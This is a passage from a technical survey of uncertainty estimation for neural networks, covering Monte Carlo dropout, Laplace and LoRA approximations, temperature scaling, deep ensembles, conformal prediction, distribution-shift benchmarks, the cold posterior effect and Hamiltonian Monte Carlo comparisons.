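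Each unit has a mask variable z, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable). If M is the matrix of trained weights leading out of a layer, one random pass uses the matrix

W = M × diag(z), with each z ~ Bernoulli(p)

so a zero removes every connection from that unit. Different masks give different weight matrices, and together these form a distribution q(w). To count as variational inference, training must have been fitting q to a posterior, and Gal and Ghahramani's main theoretical result is that it was. Their argument begins with the negative of the ELBO:

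−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term is a sum over training examples, and drawing one random mask per example, as dropout training already does, gives an unbiased estimate of it. Gal and Ghahramani explain in an appendix that q is a mixture with one component around the trained weights and another around zero, which makes the second term approximately a penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay. Apart from a constant factor, the total is the ordinary dropout loss, (1/N) Σ E(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ Σ (‖W‖² + ‖b‖²), where N is the number of examples, E the error on one of them, b the network's constant terms and λ the strength of the weight decay. Strictly, the posterior that q approximates belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a related probabilistic model that works with distributions over functions.

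For a numerical output y, they run T random passes with outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and compute

mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

The term 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data, and the remainder is the variance between passes. The weight decay λ determines τ through τ = p l² / (2Nλ), where l sets how smooth the prior expects the function to be. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is 0.22. If four passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0, their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.08, for a total variance of 0.30.

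Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested their predictions far beyond the data. Ordinary dropout predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but its predictions were widely spread. The spread kept growing with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU units, but stayed bounded when they used tanh, a function that levels off. In another test, they rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps. The network classified two of the intermediate images as a 5, and its scores for the competing digits overlapped heavily across 100 passes.

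They also compared dropout with Graves's variational method and a newer rival, probabilistic backpropagation, on ten standard datasets. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten, but its random masks explain only part of this advantage. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored −2.46, probabilistic backpropagation −2.57 and Graves's method −2.90, where higher is better. The same network with the dropout rate set to zero scored −2.59, so most of the lead over Graves's method had other causes. The dropout networks also trained for ten times as many iterations as the original set-up allowed, because they converged more slowly.

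People adopted it anyway because anyone with a dropout network could try it right away, without retraining. The table compares the methods' computational requirements for a network of 25 million weights at four bytes each, with 30 samples per prediction and, for SWAG, 20 saved directions of scatter.

| Method | Extra training | Storage | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | None | 100 MB | 1 |
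| Laplace, diagonal only | A few passes through the data, afterwards | 200 MB | 30 |
| Variational, independent weights | Slower convergence | 200 MB | 30 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | A much longer run | 3 GB | 30 |
| SWAG | Slight | 2.2 GB | 30 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | 100 MB | 30 |

Dropout adds computation only in the last column. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so a prediction need not take longer, but that requires spare hardware. Kendall and Gal's street-scene network evidently ran without it, since 50 passes often made it 50 times slower.

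### Turning disagreement into a number

For a classifier, each of these methods produces T lists of class probabilities, p₁ to p_T. With H for entropy, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is:

H(average of the pₜ) = average of the H(pₜ) + mutual information

The mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If one model predicts 99/1 and another predicts 1/99, their average is 50/50 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is the remaining 0.92 bits. Most cases are less extreme. If the models predict 90/10 and 60/40, the total is 0.81 bits, of which 0.09 is mutual information.

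The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is accurate only if the samples represent the posterior well. Suppose the true posterior has two equal peaks, with predictions of 99/1 at one and 1/99 at the other. A Laplace or SWAG approximation around the first peak would draw samples that all predict roughly 99/1. The estimates would be 0.08 bits of total uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty, instead of the correct 1 bit and 0.92 bits, so an engineer who looked only at these numbers would have too much confidence in the prediction.

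### Objections to dropout's uncertainty

Ian Osband objected that the spread of dropout's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, although epistemic uncertainty should. A network with one hidden unit shows the problem. The unit outputs 1, which is multiplied by a weight m, and dropout keeps the unit on with probability p. If every training label is 1, the average squared error is p(m − 1)² + (1 − p). Without weight decay, the best weight is m = 1 however many examples there are. With p = 0.9, the predictions then have a variance of 0.09 whether the network is trained on ten examples or ten million.

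The objection is weaker for a larger network, but it still applies. If the output is divided among 100 such units, the variance drops to about 0.001, but it still depends on the number of units and the dropout rate, not on the amount of data. One solution is to learn the rate during training, as in variational dropout, a variant described by Arbel and colleagues in which every weight has its own rate. Ordinary dropout also works better in practice than the tiny network suggests. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, the epistemic variance on familiar scenes fell by almost two-thirds when the training set quadrupled. Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost identical uncertainty once their tanh network had converged. So the variance often does shrink with more data, but with a fixed dropout rate it is not guaranteed to shrink at the right speed.

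Andrew Foong and colleagues raised a different problem, which concerns gaps in the data. Suppose the training inputs form two clusters with nothing between them. Uncertainty should rise in the gap. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units, the variance from the masks is

p(1 − p) × Σₖ vₖ² hₖ(x)²

where hₖ(x) is the output of unit k and vₖ its outgoing weight. Each squared term is flat or curves upwards as x moves along a line, so the sum never forms a hump. If the variance is 0.04 at one cluster and 0.05 at the other, it cannot exceed 0.05 anywhere between them. For a safety monitor this is a bad failure, because an input in the gap is unfamiliar and the network will not flag it.

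The proof covers only one hidden layer. Farquhar tested the related case of variational networks with independent weights and found little uncertainty in the gap with one layer but a significant amount with three. The three-layer networks still gave less uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the modern name for Neal's sampler, whose results are the nearest thing to a correct answer.

Arbel and colleagues also cite Folgoc and colleagues' finding that dropout changes the model itself, and that its predictive distribution gives zero probability to the predictive distribution exact inference would produce. They conclude that dropout captures some uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs but does not provide a valid posterior.

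Farquhar thinks the usual philosophical defence of Bayesian methods doesn't help decide whether the posterior's validity matters if its warnings are useful. That defence, which McAllister and colleagues relied on when they preferred Bayesian methods to ensembles, is that a rational agent must be Bayesian. By that standard every approximation is irrational, so there is no reason to prefer a bad approximation of the posterior to a non-Bayesian method. Farquhar would judge approximations by how well they perform on tasks that need good uncertainty estimates, which gives up the claim that Bayesian methods have special status and makes the question experimental.

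### Attempts at larger scale

Antorán Cabiscol's 2024 thesis applied the Laplace approach to the whole of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. He used the straight-line approximation of the network, for which Gaussian formulas apply, but the computation for an exact calculation still grows with the cube of either the number of weights, 25 million, or the number of examples times classes, 1.2 billion. He avoided that calculation by drawing each posterior sample as the solution to an optimisation problem, which he solved with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that trains ordinary networks. To his knowledge, nobody had done this at such a scale without assuming that some of the weights were independent.

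Language models have billions of weights, and in 2024 Papamarkou and colleagues listed only a limited number of attempts to apply Bayesian methods to them. One approach uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to tune a large model by training far fewer weights. The engineer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. A Bayesian low-rank adapter puts a posterior over B and A only.

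This needs little extra storage. A model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each would have 4.2 million uncertain weights, and storing one variance for each would add 17 megabytes. Prediction still takes a lot of compute, since ten sampled adapters require ten passes through the full model unless the engineer uses a further shortcut. The posterior also covers only what the model learned during tuning. If an engineer adapts a model to medical questions, the sampled adapters can differ in how they use its medical knowledge, but they all share the same frozen weights, so any false information in those weights is common to every sample.

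## Do simpler methods give equally good estimates?

Farquhar proposes judging approximations by their performance, so methods that aren't presented as Bayesian can be considered too. The main ones are temperature scaling, deep ensembles and conformal prediction. All three are easier to use than most Bayesian approximations, and deep ensembles have outperformed those approximations in most comparisons since 2019.

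### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for an overconfident network is to divide all its scores by a single number, the temperature T, before they go into the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With scores of 2 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling for calibrating networks, choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training. The weights stay fixed and the same class keeps the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

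On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, which did no better. The multipliers they fitted separately for each class came out nearly equal, while a full matrix overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling adjusts strange and familiar inputs in the same way, because it divides every input's scores by the same T. With two classes, the inputs stay in the same order from least to most confident, so a network that refers its least confident tenth of cases to a human will refer the same cases as before. At Gal and Ghahramani's x\*, a gap of 10 between the scores would shrink to 5 at T = 2, which still gives a probability of 99.3%. Guo and colleagues also assume that the validation data and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

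### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered a non-Bayesian alternative that needs few changes to ordinary training. An engineer trains several networks, five by default, using a proper scoring rule such as the usual cross-entropy loss. The networks have the same architecture and the same training data, but they start from different random weights and receive the examples in different orders. (An optional step adds slightly altered examples, chosen to be hard for the network.) The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of its M members' predictions:

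p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

For a numerical output, each network gives a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². With μ as the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ²

If two networks predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 3 with a variance of 2. Half of that variance is each network's noise estimate, and half comes from the difference between their predictions.

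Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on the ten datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used to test dropout. The ensembles had a better log-likelihood than dropout on eight datasets, but their point predictions also had larger errors on eight, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. In another test, they gave letters to networks trained on digits. The dropout network made very confident predictions for some letters, whereas the ensemble became more uncertain as more networks were added. The networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

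### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, which works with any trained network.

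Suppose an engineer wants sets that contain the right class 90% of the time and has 500 labelled images that were not used to train the network. For each image, she computes one minus the probability the network gave the true class, so a high score means a bad mistake. She sorts the 500 scores and takes the 451st lowest, because 90% of 501, rounded up, is 451. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}.

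The guarantee holds if the 500 images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 501 is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, so it falls among the lowest 451 with a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. This is true even if the network is inaccurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if its scores are random noise, the sets still contain the right class often enough, but only because they are large random samples of the classes.

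The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. If nine images in ten are easy and the sets cover 95% of those, they need to cover only 45% of the hard ones. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for each individual input only by always returning every label. The sets could therefore be wrong for most patients with an unusual disease.

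Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the 500 images show San Francisco and the new one shows a Boston winter, the new image is more likely to have one of the highest scores, and the 451/501 calculation no longer applies. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested several versions of the method on alternative ImageNet test sets, and coverage fell below the 90% target in nearly every case. With one common network and the simplest version, every type of image corruption pushed coverage below 90%, even at the mildest level. Larger prediction sets can offset some of the loss. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), one version kept its coverage under shift by including many more classes.

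Some newer versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as the true answers become known. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), two of them kept coverage close to 90% during both sudden and gradual shifts in the data. These methods suit demand forecasting, where the answer is known the next day, better than a car approaching an intersection, which has to act before the answer is known.

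### The 2019 comparison

Like the Bayesian methods, all of these look better on familiar data than on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues, mostly at Google, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. One of them, Lakshminarayanan, was an inventor of deep ensembles, so he was helping to evaluate his own method. They compared an ordinary network's softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer only.

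For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet. They then tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The table gives the ECE for the median corrupted version and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
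|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose steeply under heavier corruption. A T that corrects the overconfidence on clean images is too small for the greater overconfidence on blurred ones. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift and had the lowest ECE under heavy corruption, although dropout was slightly better calibrated on the median CIFAR-10 corruption. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than the ordinary network but worse predictions overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733.

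The text test used an older type of language network that sorted messages from online newsgroups into ten topics. Ovadia and colleagues then gave it messages from ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the messages from the other topics. The two last-layer methods, which save computation by treating only the last layer as uncertain, were confidently wrong more often than the ordinary network.

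The advertising test used 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an advert, and simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the entries were random. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction. Despite their better Brier scores, the ensembles had a median ECE of 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's 0.097.

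Variational inference did best on the easiest task, reading handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, but it was the hardest method to use on the other tasks. A researcher who had tested only on MNIST would have recommended it. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but when Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted the digits, it had the best Brier score by a wide margin and was much less often confidently wrong. To make it work on CIFAR-10, they had to make only some layers variational and tune the starting values carefully. They found it hard to get working on ImageNet and on the text network, and it did so badly on the advertising data that they left it out of their main charts.

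An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation and storage as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues also varied the number of networks. Most of the gain came with the first five, although increasing the number to 50 still helped a little. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results show the same pattern on ImageNet, where one network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%.

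Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better simply because they have more weights. They doubled the number of filters, the units that detect visual patterns, in the ordinary and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. Under medium and heavy corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the narrower ones.

Even the best method could perform poorly. In a final test, networks that had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA were also given sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

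### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a rival to Bayesian inference. They drew on Thomas Minka's argument that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is true and spreads weight across several only until there is enough data to identify it, whereas combining models can produce a better model than any of its parts. If ensembles are a rival, the 2019 results count against the advocates of Bayesian deep learning.

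Suppose one model predicts a 20% chance of rain every day, another predicts 80%, and it rains on 45 days out of 100. If both models start with equal prior probability, the first is about a million times more probable than the second after those 100 days, so the Bayesian average predicts 20%. A plain average of the two predicts 50%, which is much closer to the observed 45%.

Andrew Gordon Wilson replied in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) that ensembles are approximately Bayesian. In his view, a method is Bayesian if it averages over weight settings instead of relying on one. Each member of an ensemble sits at or near a different peak of the posterior, so a plain average of the members roughly approximates the Bayesian average. The variational and dropout methods in the comparison explored the area around a single peak. Nearby settings tend to make similar predictions, so a few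 well-separated points can approximate the average better than many samples from one region. In response to Minka's distinction, Wilson argued that with enough data, the members of a deep ensemble should converge on the same function, as a Bayesian average does, whereas a true combination of models would keep them distinct.

Wilson added that the comparison favoured ensembles because it did not control for computation. His objection is fair for training, since ten networks take ten times as much work as one, but less so for prediction, where Ovadia and colleagues ran the dropout networks 128 times per image and each of the ten ensemble members only once.

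Wilson's account explains why separate starting points help, but an ensemble's members still aren't a fair sample of the posterior. Training determines which peaks they reach, and the average weights them equally regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods with a much more exact approximation of the posterior on CIFAR-10. Modern methods that cover a single peak came closer to it than deep ensembles did. So closeness to the posterior cannot fully explain why ensembles can outperform other methods.

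Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian matters more for the safety argument than for an engineer, who would train the same five networks either way. McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian methods partly because they doubted that an ensemble's uncertainties could be combined meaningfully. If Wilson is right, that objection is much weaker, but advocates of Bayesian methods can no longer claim that safe AI needs the more difficult methods they recommended.

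### Would one larger network do?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a single larger network that predicts as well as an ensemble also estimates uncertainty as well. An ensemble of four ordinary networks and one much wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the usual CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in the same way. The two approaches also helped on mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the usual test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

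They then tested the usual explanation for ensembles' success, that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. Like entropy, this measure splits into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, which here is the variance between their predictions. If two members predict 90/10 and 50/50, their average prediction is 70/30, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The members' average uncertainty is 0.34, and their disagreement accounts for the other 0.08.

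Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble's members disagreed more on shifted images, but each network alone was also more uncertain about them. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which single networks were equally uncertain, the members disagreed almost equally on both. Disagreement was therefore little help in detecting unfamiliar images beyond what could already be learned from one network's softmax. They warn against treating disagreement as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty and conclude that an ensemble's members are not true samples from the posterior.

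They also examined whether ensembles resist shift unusually well. Across 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, both in accuracy and in logarithmic and Brier scores. An ensemble does better on shifted data than one of its members because it does better on all data. Neither mixing architectures nor using dropout changed this.

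This experiment and Ovadia and colleagues' test with wider networks controlled for different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width and found no benefit under heavy shift. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already performed as well as the ensemble, which is harder to achieve than doubling the width. Guo and colleagues found that making a network wider or deeper can worsen its calibration, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

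The results of Abe and colleagues weaken the safety case for ensembles but not the practical one. Training five copies of a network reliably improves performance, and someone with a fixed budget can compare that improvement with what one larger network would give. They found no other reason to prefer the ensemble. An engineer who trains several networks to get a special warning of unfamiliar inputs will mostly get better predictions instead.

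### Comparisons up to 2026

Later studies mostly confirm the ensembles' lead, although its size varies widely. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on shifts that occur in real use, rather than artificial corruptions, in tasks such as estimating poverty from satellite images. Training several Bayesian networks from different starting points and averaging their predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration. Ensembling did not bring the usual improvement when they fine-tuned large language models. In that setting, a variational last layer gave the best accuracy, and SWAG gave the best calibration.

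The most detailed recent test is by Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks to identify sleep stages from electrical recordings of mice, then tested them on genetically different mice, recordings from other laboratories, and rats. With one of their two architectures, an ensemble of ten networks reduced the average Brier score on the shifted data from 0.242 to 0.162, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 0.239. With the other architecture, the ensemble's gain was smaller, from 0.215 to 0.187. The last-layer Laplace approximation made no difference at the precision they reported. Ensembles of SWAG networks had the best average rank for logarithmic score, so modelling the area around each peak of the posterior seems to improve on using several peaks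 alone.

Sørensen and colleagues also tested abstention. With the first architecture, the ensemble cut the error rate from 5.4% to 2.7% on the recordings it kept, averaged over all rates of abstention. But none of the methods consistently improved at identifying the moments on which two human experts disagreed.

Attempts to get the benefits of an ensemble with fewer resources have had mixed results. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights, and each has a small adjustment of its own. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that full ensembles did best on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, and concludes that BatchEnsemble behaves more like one network than like several. On tabular data, there may be little to gain from any of these methods. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a single network, dropout, BatchEnsemble and a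 full ensemble tied in predictive performance on two of three shifted datasets.

The gains from ensembles are smallest for graph neural networks, which work on data about connected things, such as roads or web pages. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that in the classic image experiments, ensembles gave the correct labels roughly 20% more probability than a single network. For graph classification, the improvement was below 1%, and it was no larger with ten networks in the ensemble or on data that differed from the training data.

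## Are Bayesian predictions better when computed almost exactly?

Most research on Bayesian neural networks assumes that a closer approximation to the posterior gives better predictions. If the exact posterior predicts badly, improving the approximation is useless or even harmful. Nobody could check that assumption for a modern network until researchers used far more computation for sampling than an engineer normally would.

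### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the posteriors of two networks. One was ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the other judged whether film reviews from the IMDB website were positive or negative. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler, but ran it on the images for 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 200 for ordinary training. They also varied a temperature T, which acts on the distribution over weights and not, as in temperature scaling, on the scores:

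p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the true posterior, and a lower T gives a sharper, "colder" one. For both networks, averaged samples at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Both predicted better at lower temperatures, which is called the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and logarithmic score improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged samples beat the single network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the image classifier's Brier score and ECE.

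A temperature below 1 is hard to justify because it counts the same data several times. At T = 0.1, the formula raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as Bayes' rule would for a training set with ten copies of every example. It also raises the prior to the tenth power, which for a Gaussian prior only divides the variance by ten. In the earlier example, the two weight settings had posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0.1 these become 0.9998 and 0.0002, and the prediction at x\*, far from the training data, goes from 0.70 to 0.9997. Cooling therefore removes much of the disagreement that was supposed to provide the warning. As T approaches zero, only the peaks of the posterior remain, and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) points out that the cold posterior then approaches a deep ensemble.

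Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors. They list four papers that used stochastic-gradient sampling at temperatures below 1, two of them by accident. Four variational papers had reduced the weight of the Kullback–Leibler term in the ELBO, one of them to as little as 0.00001, which amounts to cooling the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1, so some of the good results credited to Bayesian averaging had come from something else.

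A faulty sampler could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers tested theirs on artificial data generated by the model, where T = 1 has to be best on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted method, did best at T = 1 on this data. The remaining possible causes were the prior and the likelihood.

### What explains the effect?

Laurence Aitchison attributed the cold posterior effect to the way people curate datasets. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only if S independent labellers agree on it. The right likelihood is then the probability that all S choose that label, p(y | x, w)^S, which is the ordinary likelihood cooled to T = 1/S. But Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found no cold posterior effect on two curated datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers),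 when they trained on the full datasets without altering the images. When they simulated the labellers with trained networks, the effect appeared only if they also filtered the test images. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) likewise concludes that curation explains only part of the effect.

Data augmentation has more evidence behind it. Engineers routinely train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code with augmentation switched off, and the effect disappeared. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why. If each image has K possible versions and the sampler picks one at random at every step, then over many steps each image contributes

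∏ⱼ p(y | tⱼ(x), w)^(1/K)

where tⱼ(x) is version j. This is the likelihood of the enlarged dataset at a temperature of K, which is too warm, and cooling to T = 1/K cancels it. Full cancellation would be right only if the versions were independent, and two crops of the same cat are not. Still, the best temperature moved as the formula suggests. With flips alone (K = 2), T = 1 gave the best log-likelihood. With crops, or crops and flips (K of about 100), the best T was between 0.01 and 0.1, and with a very varied set of alterations it was 0.0001 or lower.

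Augmentation can't be the only cause, however. Noci and colleagues trained without it on random subsets of SVHN and still found the effect, which grew stronger as the subsets shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. They suspect the prior, which matters more when examples are few because the log-likelihood is a sum over all the examples while the log-prior enters only once. Wenzel and colleagues had already found that a ResNet-20 with weights drawn at random from the usual Gaussian prior typically puts almost all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not fix this. Arbel and colleagues report that priors with heavier tails, which allow more very large weights, reduce the effect.

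Kapoor and colleagues think most of these causes come down to one fault, which is that the model assumes too much noise in the labels. In regression, an engineer can set the noise variance directly. A softmax classifier has no such setting. If every list of class probabilities were equally plausible beforehand, then after seeing one label the expected probability of that label would be only 2/(C + 1) for C classes, or 2% with 100 classes. At temperature T it becomes

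(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is 50.5% at T = 0.01. Real priors over weights do not make all class probabilities equally plausible, so the actual figures will differ. But Ben Adlam and colleagues had found the same thing in Gaussian process regression, where a formula gives the posterior exactly: cold posteriors did better when the model overestimated the noise. Poor approximation is therefore not needed to produce the effect.

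Kapoor and colleagues then added a term that favours confident predictions on the training images, and cooling no longer helped, even with augmentation. Marek and colleagues showed that the approximation used there had also changed the likelihood, so they designed a proper prior that favours confident predictions without doing so. It raised test accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10 from 89% to almost 94% without cooling (T = 1), close to what a cold posterior achieves. The stronger versions of this prior worked only if sampling started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. Marek and colleagues concede that cooling is still the practical choice.

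Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that the cold posterior effect occurs only if the posterior underfits, meaning that some other distribution over weights would do better on both the training data and new data. Cooling always improves the average fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged, because the rate of improvement as 1/T rises equals a variance, which can't be negative. If cooling also improves the test predictions, the cooler distribution is better on both counts. This result describes the effect more than it explains it, since a bad prior, data augmentation and overstated noise can all cause underfitting. Zhang also shows that a cold posterior is the true posterior of a different model, with its own prior and likelihood. Cooling can therefore be justified in Bayesian terms, though in practice this means choosing the model by trying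 out temperatures.

Some researchers doubt that a better model would make averaging worthwhile. In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) used the Laplace approximation, which shrinks to an ordinary point estimate as the temperature T approaches zero. On four image datasets without augmentation, the lowest temperature was almost always the most accurate, so averaging did not improve accuracy. Some averaging could improve calibration, but it reduced accuracy on all but one dataset. The result covers a single peak of the posterior and is weak evidence about averaging over several. Lower temperatures also helped outside classification in *Priors Matter* (2025), where networks learned to play simple video games.

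### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues at New York University and Google have come closest to an exact answer, with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) experiment. The group included Andrew Gordon Wilson, who had argued that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. HMC, the modern form of Neal's sampler, simulates a long stretch of motion for each sample, using gradients from the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error.

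On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a full pass through 40,960 training images. Izmailov and colleagues did three runs of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 samples from each run. The three runs took over 60 million passes in total, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov and colleagues used T = 1 and no augmentation, both for HMC and for the methods compared with it. The table compares accuracy on the usual test images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, the same kind of test that Ovadia and colleagues had used. The last column gives the average distance from HMC's predicted probabilities on the usual images, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

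| Method | Accuracy, usual images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 0.074 (between runs) |
| Single ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 0.136 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.32% | 78.80% | 0.110 |

Without cooling, the Bayesian average beat ordinary training and ensembles on both the usual images and the film reviews. On the reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than any other temperature tested. This contradicts Wenzel and colleagues, who had not used augmentation on the reviews either. The disagreement may be partly due to the priors, which had a variance of 1/40 in the HMC experiment and 1 in the earlier one.

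HMC won on images, but data augmentation, such as flipping and cropping the photographs, apparently improves accuracy more than a nearly exact posterior does. Wenzel and colleagues report 92.22% accuracy for a single ordinary ResNet-20 trained with augmentation for 200 passes. The comparison is loose, since the HMC network had different normalisation layers and 18% fewer training images.

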